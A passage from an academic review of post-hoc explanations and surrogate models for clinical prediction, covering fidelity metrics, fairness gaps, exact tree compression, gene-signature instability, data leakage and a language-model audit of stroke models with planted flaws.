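Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, likewise accepts approximations within stated limits, provided that researchers test what the approximations suggest. The main example is a study of pancreas tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Researchers trained networks to tell the two kinds of tissue apart and used methods that highlight what influenced the networks' classifications. These led them to suspect that fat cells lie closer to the hormone-producing islets in people with diabetes. They then measured the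 distances and confirmed the difference statistically, adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

The researchers checked that finding in the tissue, so it no longer depends on whether the explanation described the network correctly. A doctor who must quickly decide whether to believe a prediction has no such check. Oh defends explanations as a source of scientific hypotheses, and admits that the paper doesn't say how tight the limits have to be.

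Oh also argues that a surrogate simplifies a black box in much the same way as an interpretable model simplifies the world, so anyone who accepts one should accept the other. But the comparison leaves out that a doctor can see exactly how an interpretable model reached its prediction, even when the prediction is wrong. A surrogate may misrepresent how the black box reached its prediction, and that prediction may also be wrong.

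### What an approximate explanation can do for a doctor

Hatherley and colleagues claim three practical benefits for post hoc explanations. One is functional understanding, the ability to predict how a model's output will change when its inputs change. They cite an experiment in which explanations improved this ability. A doctor can have this understanding without knowing anything about the network's layers.

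It is reasonable for doctors to want to predict a black box's behaviour, but this makes fidelity more important. A doctor who uses a surrogate to make these predictions will be wrong wherever the surrogate's output differs from the black box's.

The type of data also matters. Ghassemi and colleagues object that doctors who look at a heatmap tend to assume the network responded to the same features in the highlighted area that they would have noticed. Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images. A variable such as blood glucose has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason for a prediction. That removes one source of confusion, but the surrogate may still identify a variable that the original model didn't rely on.

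The second benefit is better decisions. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI system provided heatmaps. But a heatmap isn't a surrogate model, and their article also cites experiments in which explanations made the combined performance of people and AI worse. In another study they cite, explanations that contained no information about the model produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones. A trial of explanations should therefore include a group of doctors who receive plausible but uninformative ones. If they improve just as much, the benefit may come from stopping to think rather than from understanding the model.

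Third, Hatherley and colleagues claim that explanations help clinicians justify their decisions. They concede that knowing why a model made a prediction doesn't show that the prediction is right, so they would combine the explanation with information about who designed the system, what data they used, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. Ghassemi and colleagues could accept nearly all of this, since most of the justification would then come from validation. The surrogate adds to that justification only if it helps a doctor recognise that a particular patient is one of the exceptions.

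Finally, Hatherley and colleagues accuse the critics of a double standard. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and medicine relies on those reasons anyway. The comparison is partly fair, but a human colleague can answer follow-up questions and takes responsibility for the advice. A colleague's habits of reasoning also affect only their own patients, while a flawed surrogate could mislead doctors in every hospital that buys the system.

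### Students in use and surrogates for developers

The objection mostly fails when a student model has replaced its teacher and people can read the student. Babic and colleagues define an interpretable model as one whose explanation uses the same function that produces the output. A small tree trained on a network's predictions meets this definition once the hospital uses the tree in place of the network. The first step of their argument is then false, because the black box no longer makes the predictions. If the tree's prediction for a patient differs from the network's, that doesn't make the explanation wrong, although the tree's prediction may be worse.

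Accountability is also more complicated for a student model than for a model fitted to outcomes. In Lan and colleagues' formula for atrial fibrillation, hypertension lowers the predicted risk. A doctor can see this in the formula, but an investigator who wanted to know why would have to examine the teacher network and the artificial patients in its training data. A hospital that installs a student model should therefore keep the teacher and its training data, even if it never uses the teacher for another prediction.

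The two sides nearly agree, however, about surrogates that developers use to look for faults. Babic and colleagues accept that generating testable hypotheses from many approximations of a black box may help researchers. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues also think explanations can be useful for examining a model's general behaviour, though not for individual patients. Sullivan suggests that a looser standard may be enough for debugging, where an explanation that is probably right can still be useful.

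This is because developers can check what they find. When Bastani and colleagues' tree linked nail infections to a low risk of diabetes, they went back to the patient records. If the tree had been wrong, they would have lost only the time spent checking, whereas the same mistake at the bedside could affect a patient's treatment before anyone noticed it.

Regulators who see only the explanation a company chooses to submit are in a weaker position than developers. Tekkesinoglu (2026) warns in *When Explanations Deceive* that explanations meant to ensure accountability can hide a system's limitations, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment with student grades, three of the ten trees left out gender, although changing it still altered the black box's predictions. A company with ten such trees could submit one of those three, which would hide the effect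 of gender. Regulators should therefore ask for access to the black box itself so that they can run their own tests.

### What patients are owed

Much of this dispute is empirical. Researchers can measure how often a surrogate is wrong about individual patients, whether doctors catch more of a model's mistakes when they have an explanation, and whether explanations reveal faults that validation misses. If surrogates did badly on all three tests, there would be little support for Hatherley and colleagues' defence of them, whereas good results would make "ersatz understanding" the wrong description of what doctors gain from them.

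Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same results. Holm argues that validation can be enough for some medical decisions, but not for those that a doctor and patient should make together. In an example taken from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her about the side effects and the system's accuracy, but not why it ranked this treatment above the others. Holm thinks she needs that reason to make an informed choice.

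The patient might be able to choose well without knowing the reason for a recommendation, if she knew her chances with each treatment and how certain the estimates were. A validated black box could supply both. But the reason could also matter to her. If the system recommended the operation because of an inherited gene variant, she might want to warn her sisters.

Holm's argument also supports interpretable models more than it supports surrogates. If the woman is entitled to the reason for the recommendation, giving her one that may be false doesn't meet that obligation. Holm replies that explanation methods may one day be as dependable as the simplified models that scientists use. Until then, a doctor who passes on a surrogate's reasons should at least tell the woman that they are approximate.

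Babic and colleagues make their own exception for questions of fairness. They imagine a system that predicts the extent of patients' kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. Here they would use an interpretable model from the outset, with rules fixed in advance, and would accept some loss of accuracy to make the procedure fair. They would choose the more accurate model for detecting abnormal heart rhythms.

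A surrogate would be little use to a patient refused dialysis, because two patients could get the same result from the surrogate and different decisions from the black box. If the decision came from a point score instead, the patient could check the total, dispute a wrong entry and see that the same rule applied to everyone else. Even if a trial showed that the black box saved more lives, it wouldn't settle whether that benefit justified refusing someone treatment without giving the actual reason.

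This exception may cover much more than dialysis. A model that predicts death in intensive care looks like a diagnostic aid while there are enough beds, but when two patients need the last bed, staff may use its predictions to choose between them. By Babic and colleagues' reasoning, the hospital should then be using an interpretable model, which it would have had to choose long before the beds ran out.

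## How faithful the simplified models are

Most objections to surrogates would be weak if surrogates rarely misdescribed the complex model. How often they do depends on how fidelity is measured, and the same surrogate can look excellent on one common measure and worthless on another.

### Four measures of fidelity

Label agreement is the share of patients for whom two models give the same yes-or-no answer. Suppose a complex model raises an alarm for 80 of 1,000 patients. A surrogate that never raises an alarm agrees with it on the other 920, so label agreement is 92%, even though the surrogate doesn't help predict which patients will trigger an alarm.

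F1 avoids this problem by leaving out the patients for whom neither model raises an alarm. With the complex model's alarms in place of patients' diagnoses, the formula becomes

F1 = 2 × shared alarms / (complex model's alarms + surrogate's alarms)

Three possible surrogates for this model would score as follows:

| Surrogate's alarms | Alarms shared with the complex model | Label agreement | F1 |
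|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 92% | 0 |
| 80 | 60 | 96% | 0.75 |
| 80 | 76 | 99.2% | 0.95 |

A hospital that required 95% agreement would accept the surrogate in the middle row, even though it misses a quarter of the alarms it is supposed to explain.

Both measures also depend on the alarm threshold. If a ward acts at a 10% risk, a surrogate's 11% counts as a perfect match for the complex model's 90%. Comparing the predicted log-odds directly avoids this, and R² is one way to do it:

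R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − m)²

Here f is the complex model's log-odds for a patient, g is the surrogate's, and m is the average of f over all patients. A perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate that gives everyone the average scores 0. Scores can also be negative. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a simple mistake that can cause this. Taking the coefficients from the most obvious place in a tool's output reversed every local surrogate, so each predicted a rise where the complex model predicted a fall.

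R² depends on how much the patients' predicted risks differ. Suppose a surrogate's log-odds are typically off by 0.3, enough to turn a 10% risk into about 13%. Across a whole hospital, where the log-odds might have a standard deviation of 1.5, R² is 0.96. On a ward of similar patients, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same errors give an R² of 0.64.

The mean absolute difference, the average size of f − g, doesn't have this problem. But it gives equal weight to errors of the same size in log-odds, even though some matter far more than others. For example, raising a risk from 0.1% to 0.2% changes the log-odds as much as raising it from 33% to 50%. No single measure is enough, so a study should report at least F1 at the ward's own threshold and the mean absolute difference.

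### Fidelity for different groups

These figures are averages, so fidelity may still be poor for some patients. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared fidelity between groups of people in four datasets, including one of 21,139 intensive care patients. When a small decision tree imitated a logistic regression that predicted death, label agreement between the two models differed by only 1.2 percentage points between men and women. The difference was 8.1 points on a version of the C statistic that measured how well the tree ranked patients the regression had flagged above those it had not.

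That gap may be imprecise, because the test group had only about 2,100 patients and the regression probably gave few of them a risk above 50%, the threshold for flagging a patient. The gap was larger in data on law students, where LIME agreed with a neural network 21 percentage points less often for one racial group than for students overall. On the intensive care data, LIME explanations with fewer variables had larger gaps between the sexes, so shortening an explanation can make it less fair.

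Balagopalan and colleagues also proved that a surrogate misstates the difference in alarm rates between two groups by exactly the difference between its average errors for those groups. Suppose a complex model flags 8% of both women and men, while its surrogate flags 10% of women and 6% of men. The surrogate's average errors are +2 and −2 points, so an auditor who looked only at the surrogate would see a four-point difference that isn't in the complex model. Opposite errors could hide a real difference.

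### What fidelity implies about accuracy

Fidelity does put a limit on how far a student's accuracy can differ from its teacher's. If the student is wrong about a patient, either the teacher is wrong too or the two disagree. Counting the patients in each group gives

student's error rate ≤ teacher's error rate + rate of disagreement

The error rates of a teacher model and its student can't differ by more than the rate at which the two disagree. For example, a teacher might classify 85 of 100 patients correctly, and its student might agree with it on 95 of them. The teacher makes 15 errors. The student makes 20 if the teacher is right in all five disagreements, and 10 if the student is right in all five. The student's accuracy is therefore between 80% and 90%.

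Measuring disagreement doesn't require outcomes, so a hospital could use recent patients whose outcomes nobody knows yet. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) builds guarantees for complex models this way and also proposes the method for checking a distilled replacement. If the two models disagree on 50 of 1,000 patients, the paper's formula allows for chance in the sample and gives an upper limit of about 7% on the true rate of disagreement, with 99% confidence. A student of the teacher with 85% accuracy would then be at least 78% accurate.

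Such guarantees can be very loose. In an image-recognition test by Bazinet and colleagues, the method guaranteed an error rate of at most 35% for a network that misclassified 6% of test images. The inequality also doesn't show which patients the student gets wrong. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients in the first example die, and the complex model's 80 alarms include 30 of them. The complex model then makes 50 false alarms and misses 20 deaths, so its accuracy is 93%. The surrogate that never raises an alarm misses all 50 deaths, yet its accuracy is 95%.

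A copy can also be more accurate than the original because it smooths out small irregularities, which may explain why the student in Che and colleagues' study outperformed its teacher. In *Smoothing the Black-Box*, Jiménez and Pujol (2026) copied forests, boosted trees and networks that returned only yes or no. They fitted each copy to the distance from each artificial case to the nearest case with the opposite answer. Small irregularities in the original barely affect these distances, so the copy tends not to reproduce them.

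These copies were generally more accurate on test data than copies trained on the yes-or-no answers alone. They also had higher fidelity when the number of artificial cases was small or moderate. But Jiménez and Pujol measured fidelity on artificial cases spread evenly over the possible inputs, which real patients are not. Smoothing out the original model's irregularities is welcome in a student, which replaces that model. In a surrogate it is an error, because the original model still makes the predictions and still has the irregularities.

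A simplified model's accuracy is poor evidence that it is faithful to the original. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* builds predictors out of explanations and tests them against the true outcomes. The black box had a C statistic of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model, and the predictors built from its explanations were nearly as accurate as the black box. This is encouraging, but the paper acknowledges that an unfaithful explanation could also score well, for the wrong reasons. The same doubt applies to Han and colleagues' regressions on language models' answers.

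### An audit of 32 stroke models

Researchers seldom know exactly what is wrong with a model built from real patients, so they can't easily tell whether a description of it is complete. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, solved this by deliberately building flaws into their models. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. The models used 25 facts about each patient on entry, such as age, consciousness and blood pressure, to predict either death within six months, or death or dependency at six months. Liu and Yang trained the models on the 11,749 patients who entered before April 1995 and tested them on the 7,686 who entered later.

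For each outcome, Liu and Yang trained a logistic regression with curves for the continuous variables, an additive model with pairwise terms, boosted trees and a neural network. They kept these eight clean models and made three flawed copies of each, with one flaw per copy:

- **Underestimated group:** They subtracted 1.0 from the log-odds of patients who met two or three conditions, which turns a 50% risk into 27%.
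- **Reversed risk factor:** They reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that older age, for example, lowered the predicted risk.
- **Implausible step:** They added or subtracted 1.0 above some value of age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke began.

GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which ones had flaws. It could invent patients, get the model's predictions for them and run calculations, but it could not see inside the model. It had to write a formula that imitated the model and list the model's problems and any relationships a doctor would not expect. A program scored the replies using rules Liu and Yang had fixed in advance.

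The formulas served as global surrogates. On the test patients, they reproduced the models' log-odds with a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for surrogates that an analyst fitted by ordinary regression. The table gives the C statistic of the clean model for death, and the average fidelity for all eight models of each kind:

| Model | C statistic | R², language model | R², analyst | Mean absolute difference, language model | Mean absolute difference, analyst |
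|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.794 | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Additive model | 0.794 | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Boosted trees | 0.792 | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.789 | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |

The language model's average error across all 32 models was 0.126, enough to turn a 10% risk into about 11%. For the neural networks, the error was 0.269, enough to turn a 10% risk into nearly 13%.

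The language model's formulas left 2.4% of the variation unexplained, compared with 4.1% for the analyst's surrogates, but they were about three times as long. They had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two variables, while the analyst's surrogates had 42. Liu and Yang admit that the result is "not an account that a clinician reads at a glance". Even 42 terms are too many for that. They did not test formulas with ten or fifteen terms, so the study doesn't show how much fidelity a readable surrogate would lose.

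A hospital could have used the logistic regression instead of the network, because the regression ranked patients at least as well. The C statistics for both outcomes ranged only from 0.789 to 0.794. The regression was also the model that the formulas imitated best.

Liu and Yang found the networks hardest to match, though they had expected the boosted trees to be. Their networks were small, with one or two hidden layers of at most 32 units each, and larger ones may be much harder. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos found that the fidelity of LIME's linear models fell quickly as layers were added to the network being explained. Ordinary trees stopped improving or got worse beyond two or three layers. Their own neural decision tree kept a high R², but it is harder to read.

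### Finding flaws and learning about patients

The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. It missed only the smallest reversal, which concerned the effect of a visual and spatial disorder on the risk of death.

This is strong evidence that querying a model can reveal serious flaws, but it doesn't show that doing so requires a language model. A program that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 planted flaws, although it had a list of known risk factors and they knew what kinds of flaw to look for. The language model's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so neither result shows how well an auditor would find an unexpected kind. Most of the planted flaws were also large.

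The language model reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 60% failed. For steps and subgroups, the check required an average shift of at least 0.25 in the log-odds. Most of the failures were real features of the model that were too small to pass. Boosted trees, for example, are made of steps, and the language model listed an average of 19 problems per run for them, compared with 1.5 for the logistic regressions. But 164 reports (15% of those checked) described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model at all.

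In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the language model listed the planted flaw first. But it also listed problems in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 of those, Liu and Yang could not find the first problem listed. A hospital therefore can't assume that the first item is serious, but it can test any item by querying the model again, without waiting for patients' outcomes.

Learning about patients was much harder. The language model extracted 601 unexpected relationships from the clean models, such as two findings that together raised risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Only 68 (11%) held in patients who entered the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. All 17 well-known relationships in the comparison held, so the test could detect strong effects.

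A high R² doesn't prevent this, because a faithful surrogate also copies the chance patterns the model learned from its training patients. Checking the relationships against the training data raised the share that held later to 33%. An ordinary regression scan of the same data, which needed no black box or language model, did about as well after the same check, at 30%. The scan had also found 16 of the 19 distinct relationships from the language model that passed both tests. A researcher studying stroke should therefore start with the patients' data, since a surrogate is more useful for learning about the model.

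### Exact copies of tree ensembles

A tree ensemble can be simplified with perfect fidelity. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) shows how to turn a forest into a single tree that gives the same yes-or-no answer for every possible patient. Such a tree always exists, because one can be built by attaching the second tree of the forest to every leaf of the first, the third to every leaf of the second, and so on. Each path through the combined tree then determines every vote in the forest.

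Combining ten trees with eight leaves each into one tree could produce 8¹⁰, or about a billion, leaves. Most are redundant, so Vidal and colleagues look for the smallest tree that gives the same answers as the forest. The forest's cut-offs divide the possible patients into boxes, and the forest gives every patient in a box the same answer. With eight variables and five cut-offs for each, there are 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, boxes. The program finds the best tree for small groups of boxes, stores the results and combines them into trees for larger groups.

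Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and the time grows steeply with the number of variables. Vidal and colleagues tested forests of ten trees, each at most three questions deep. Two of their datasets were medical, one on breast cancer with nine variables and one on diabetes with eight. The average results were as follows:

| | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
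|---|---|---|
| Leaves in the forest | 61 | 54 |
| Exact tree with the fewest leaves | 890 leaves | 170 leaves |
| Time to find it | 23 minutes | 18 seconds |
| Exact tree with the fewest levels | 2,279 leaves | 460 leaves |
| Time to find it | 39 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| The same tree after pruning | 36 leaves | 79 leaves |

The exact trees were much larger than the forests they replaced. The shallowest breast cancer tree has 12 or 13 levels, so a doctor could follow one patient's path through it but could not take in the whole tree. The XGBoost model for intensive care has 300 trees and 40 inputs, so an exact single tree for it would probably be far from feasible. The method also reproduces only the forest's yes-or-no answers, and a tree that matched every predicted risk would usually have to be even larger.

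Pruning removed any question that didn't separate any training patients from each other. The breast cancer tree shrank from 2,279 leaves to 36, so nearly all of its leaves had covered combinations of findings that no training patient had. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every training patient, but it may disagree with it on a new patient with an unusual combination. Accuracy on test patients fell from 95.3% to 94.6% for breast cancer and rose from 74.6% to 75.0% for diabetes.

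A less ambitious method keeps the ensemble but makes it smaller. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) uses one program to remove trees and reweight the rest, and a second to search for any possible patient for whom the old and new ensembles give different answers. If the second program finds one, the first tries again with that patient included. When the search finds none, the two ensembles provably give the same answers. Ensembles of 50 trees shrank to 20 for breast cancer and 25 for diabetes, and the faster version of the method took about 15 seconds. The smaller ensembles save computing time, but even 20 weighted trees are too many for a person to combine easily in their head.

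*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes newer methods that guarantee the simplified model will give the same answers as the original ensemble only for plausible patients. One of these methods also requires the original ensemble to be confident. Limiting the guarantee allows more compression and is a sensible compromise, provided that the hospital knows when a patient falls outside it, since those may be the patients for whom a doctor most wants an explanation.

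### Matching predictions without matching reasons

As the COMPAS example showed, two models can give similar predictions for different reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured this in 11 language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They wanted to know whether researchers could explain a closed model by studying an open one, whose internal workings they can inspect.

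In one study, researchers gave several models 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text, and recorded the log-odds of a "yes". They then deleted one sentence at a time and measured the change. For each pair of models, they calculated the squared correlation, which is 1 when the two models' figures, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a straight line. The median was 0.718 for the predictions, 0.451 for the effects of deleting a sentence, and 0.168 for the effects of deleting a single word. Repeated measurements of the same model agreed much better, at 0.913 or more, so random variation explains little of the disagreement over sentences.

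Part of the agreement in predictions came from the models giving the right answers. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the medians were much closer, at 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for the effects of sentences. Among those that both models also answered correctly, the order reversed, with 0.214 for predictions and 0.559 for effects. Log-odds vary less within this narrower set, which tends to lower the correlation between predictions. These results therefore do not show that models always agree more on answers than on reasons. But the median agreement on reasons did not exceed 0.56 in any of these comparisons.

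The averages also hide cases in which one model can be used to predict another's behavior well. Chlenski and colleagues used an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, to predict which sentence of the passage most influenced GPT-4o. When one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, the prediction was right 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other questions and 29% by chance. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the cases in which the prediction was reliable.

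None of these models was trained to imitate another, so the figures don't show how often a clinical surrogate misrepresents how the complex model reaches its predictions. They do show why checking the surrogate's predictions isn't enough to find out, since a surrogate with high fidelity can still leave out the variable that most affects the complex model's output.

Developers could run a similar test on a clinical surrogate by changing one input at a time in both models and comparing the effects. If raising a patient's lactate by 1 mmol/L adds 0.5 to the complex model's log-odds and nothing to the surrogate's, the surrogate misrepresents lactate's effect in the complex model for that patient, even if its R² is 0.98.

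## Whether the same simplification comes out again

A simplified model can be accurate and faithful even if its form depends largely on chance. With other patients, or just a different random seed, the developers might have ended up with different variables, a different tree or a different explanation. This hardly matters to a doctor who only wants a risk estimate, as long as the estimate stays about the same, but it matters a great deal to anyone who reads the result as medical knowledge and assumes that the selected variables are more important than the rest. For example, a researcher may look for a drug that acts on the selected genes, or a hospital may stop ordering a blood test that a score leaves out.

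### Two interchangeable blood markers

Suppose a hospital wants to predict length of stay from the blood tests of 200 patients. Two of the markers, A and B, are nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.99, and each has a correlation of 0.30 with length of stay. The developers choose markers with the lasso, which drops variables by penalising the size of their coefficients. To find out how much the choice depends on the particular patients, they use the bootstrap. They draw 200 patients at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, then fit the lasso to this sample, and repeat both steps many times.

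The correlations shift slightly from one resample to the next. With everything on a common scale and a penalty of λ = 0.2, two of the resamples might look like this:

| | First resample | Second resample |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of A with length of stay | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Correlation of B with length of stay | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Lasso coefficient of A | 0.11 | 0 |
| Lasso coefficient of B | 0 | 0.10 |

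The lasso applies the same penalty to a coefficient whether it belongs to A or B, and the two markers fit the data almost equally well, so a difference of 0.01 determines which one stays. Over many resamples, the lasso keeps only A about 46% of the time, only B about 46%, and both about 8%.

The two models make nearly the same predictions. Take a patient whose A is 1.5 standard deviations above average and whose B is 1.4 above. If the standard deviation of length of stay is five days, the first model predicts a stay 0.8 days longer than average and the second 0.7 days longer. But someone who saw only the first model would conclude that A matters and B doesn't, and someone who saw only the second would conclude the opposite.

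### Gene signatures for breast cancer

The best-known real case began in 2002, when Laura van 't Veer and colleagues studied breast tumours from 78 patients. They ranked thousands of genes by how closely each gene's activity was correlated with whether the cancer spread within five years, and used the top 70 as a "signature" for predicting spread. Other groups published signatures too, but the lists had few genes in common. Two of them, with 456 and 231 genes, shared only 17.

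In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) ruled out the research groups' different patients and equipment as the explanation for their disagreement. They applied van 't Veer's method repeatedly to van 't Veer's own data, each time choosing 77 of the 96 patients at random and listing the top 70 genes. Two such lists shared 33.7 genes on average, although any two samples had at least 58 patients in common. With the bootstrap, which better imitates separate studies, the average overlap fell to 12.2 genes.

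They traced this to the large number of genes with similar correlations to the outcome. Of the 5,852 genes they analysed, 1,234 were related to the outcome, allowing for about 10% false positives. The strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5, but with 77 patients, a gene's correlation typically varies by about 0.1 by chance, so a gene that ranks near the top in one group of patients can easily rank far down in another.

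The problem also appeared in other datasets. In *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2005) reanalysed the seven largest studies that had used gene activity to predict cancer outcomes, randomly dividing the patients into training and validation groups many times. The gene lists depended strongly on which patients were in the training group, and in five of the seven studies the signatures classified patients no better than chance. In *Interpretation of microarray data in cancer* (2007), the same researchers drew 500 samples of 78 patients from the 97 in van 't Veer's data and listed the top 50 genes for each sample. In all, 564 different genes appeared on at least one list, and only 14 of the 70 published genes appeared on more than half.

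In *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006) calculated that two breast cancer studies would typically need several thousand patients each for half the genes on their lists to match. In *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, Kim (2009) tested this kind of estimate by pooling 1,372 tumour samples from eight datasets. Lists of 100 genes overlapped by 1.3% on average when each came from 100 patients, and by 16.6% when each came from 600. The 16.6% overstates the agreement to expect between separate studies, because two random groups of 600 from the same pool share about 260 patients.

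If so many gene lists predict the outcome, a list's ability to predict it is poor evidence that its genes drive the disease. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) showed this with signatures unrelated to cancer. One came from a study of laughter after meals and another from the brains of mice that had lost fights. Both were significantly associated with survival in 295 breast cancer patients. The paper also compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight (60%) were not significantly better than the random sets, and 11 were worse than the typical random set.

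This happens because fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and a tumour's growth rate affects the activity of a huge number of genes. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from genes that are active together in normal tissue. In the tumours, 58% of the genes measured were correlated with this index, so a random list of 100 genes would include about 58 of them. When they adjusted for the index, nearly all of the association with survival disappeared for both published and random signatures.

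Researchers with their own signature objected in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* that the three unrelated signatures had fairly weak effects and that Venet and colleagues had tested them on only one group of patients. The first point is fair, but the second doesn't affect the main result, because Venet and colleagues repeated the comparison with random genes in another group of nearly 400 patients, and the published signatures did even worse there.

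But breast cancer may be an unusually bad case. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* tested more than five million random signatures. Only 1,138 predicted the outcome in each of three groups of patients, and none did so in a fourth. Good predictions in several groups are therefore better evidence about a signature's genes in pancreatic cancer than in breast cancer.

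### Choosing variables before splitting the data

Developers often defend an unstable list of variables by saying that it predicts well. But choosing the variables using all the patients, and only then setting some aside for testing, can inflate the measured accuracy. Lin and colleagues describe doing this with their heart patients.

Suppose there are 100 patients and 7,000 measurements, none of which is related to the outcome or to each other. By chance alone, the measurement most strongly correlated with the outcome will have a correlation of nearly 0.4. If researchers use data from all 100 patients to choose that measurement, the correlation will tend to hold among the test patients too, and the model will seem to work. The correlation would vanish in the test group if they had used only the training patients to choose it.

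Radiomics is especially prone to this error because it computes hundreds or thousands of measurements, such as a tumour's shape and texture, from each scan, often for only a few hundred patients. Demircioğlu (2021), in *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, analysed ten radiomics datasets both ways. Selecting the variables first raised the best model's C statistic in all ten, by 0.02 to 0.15. For one group of lung cancer patients it rose from 0.62 to 0.77, which made a weak model look useful. For 100 prostate cancer cases with 7,105 measurements each, it rose from 0.85 to a perfect 1.

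The error also distorts which features seem important in a model. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted attention problems from brain scans. In a dataset of several hundred young people, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.01 when they selected features correctly and 0.48 when they selected them using all the data. Across their datasets and prediction tasks, the coefficients of the incorrect models had a median correlation of 0.39 to 0.72 with those of the correct ones, so a reader would have drawn different conclusions about which brain connections matter. The largest dataset, with nearly 8,000 children, was the least affected.

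Selecting variables within each training group is necessary but not sufficient, because developers also try many kinds of model and report the best. Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, measured this effect on 32 datasets, keeping half of the patients aside for a final test. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation gave an average C statistic of 0.754, but the models reached 0.662 in the final test. Nested cross-validation, which chooses the model in an inner loop and tests it on patients outside that loop, also gave 0.662. On 110 non-radiomic datasets with few variables, ordinary cross-validation was almost unbiased.

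### Risks that change for the individual patient

A model's C statistic can be stable while its predictions for individuals are not. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, developed a model from 500 participants, repeated the process on bootstrap resamples, and applied all the resulting models to the original participants. The C statistic fell between 0.77 and 0.82 for 95% of the models, but the predicted risks for the same person varied widely. This can happen because the C statistic summarises all pairs of patients. Two models may rank the patients as a whole equally well even if one gives Anna a 10% risk and Ben 30%, and the other gives them the reverse.

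In *Predicting 7-year-olds mental health in the perinatal period* (2026), which used data from a British birth cohort, 95% of the bootstrap models gave a risk between 10% and 30% for a child with a predicted risk of 20%. The paper describes this as good stability because the whole range is above the 8% threshold for high risk. That is reasonable if the model is only used to decide which families get extra support. It is less reassuring if someone tells the parents that the risk is 20%. A child with a predicted risk close to 8% could also easily fall on either side of the threshold.

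### Explanations that change between runs and methods

Surrogates add another source of randomness. LIME fits its local model to randomly generated patients, so two runs can give different explanations for the same patient and complex model. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured this by repeating the explanations and comparing their weights with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the weights have the same proportions. On their eight datasets, linear LIME scored between 0.98 and 0.999.

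These scores are less impressive than they look. If one run gives lactate a weight of 0.50 and breathing rate 0.48, and the next run swaps the two, the similarity is still 0.999, but a doctor would see a different main reason. A stable explanation can also be wrong. On the breast cancer data, linear LIME missed almost half the variation in the network's predictions, yet its stability was 0.997. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos point out that near-perfect stability often just means the surrogate is too rigid to follow the complex model. Explanations also varied more between similar patients than between runs. On the same data, the average similarity between a patient's explanation and those of the two nearest patients was 0.81.

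Different explanation methods can disagree even without any randomness, because they calculate different things. Take the earlier patient with a lactate of 4.5 mmol/L, on the flat part of the curve after the log-odds of death have risen from −3 to −1 between 2 and 4. Using the definitions that Jin and colleagues give for the first three methods, the results for lactate are as follows:

| Method | What it calculates | Result for lactate |
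|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Size of the slope at the patient's value | 0 |
| Gradient × input | Slope multiplied by the patient's value | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from a lactate of 1 | Average slope from 1 to 4.5, multiplied by the distance | +2 |
| Integrated gradients from a lactate of 3 | The same, starting from 3 | +1 |
| LIME with a wide neighbourhood | Slope of a line fitted to artificial patients | +0.33 per mmol/L |

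Each result correctly measures something different, so repeating the calculations wouldn't bring them closer together. The zeros show the effect of a small change in lactate from 4.5, and the +2 comes from comparing 4.5 with a lactate of 1.

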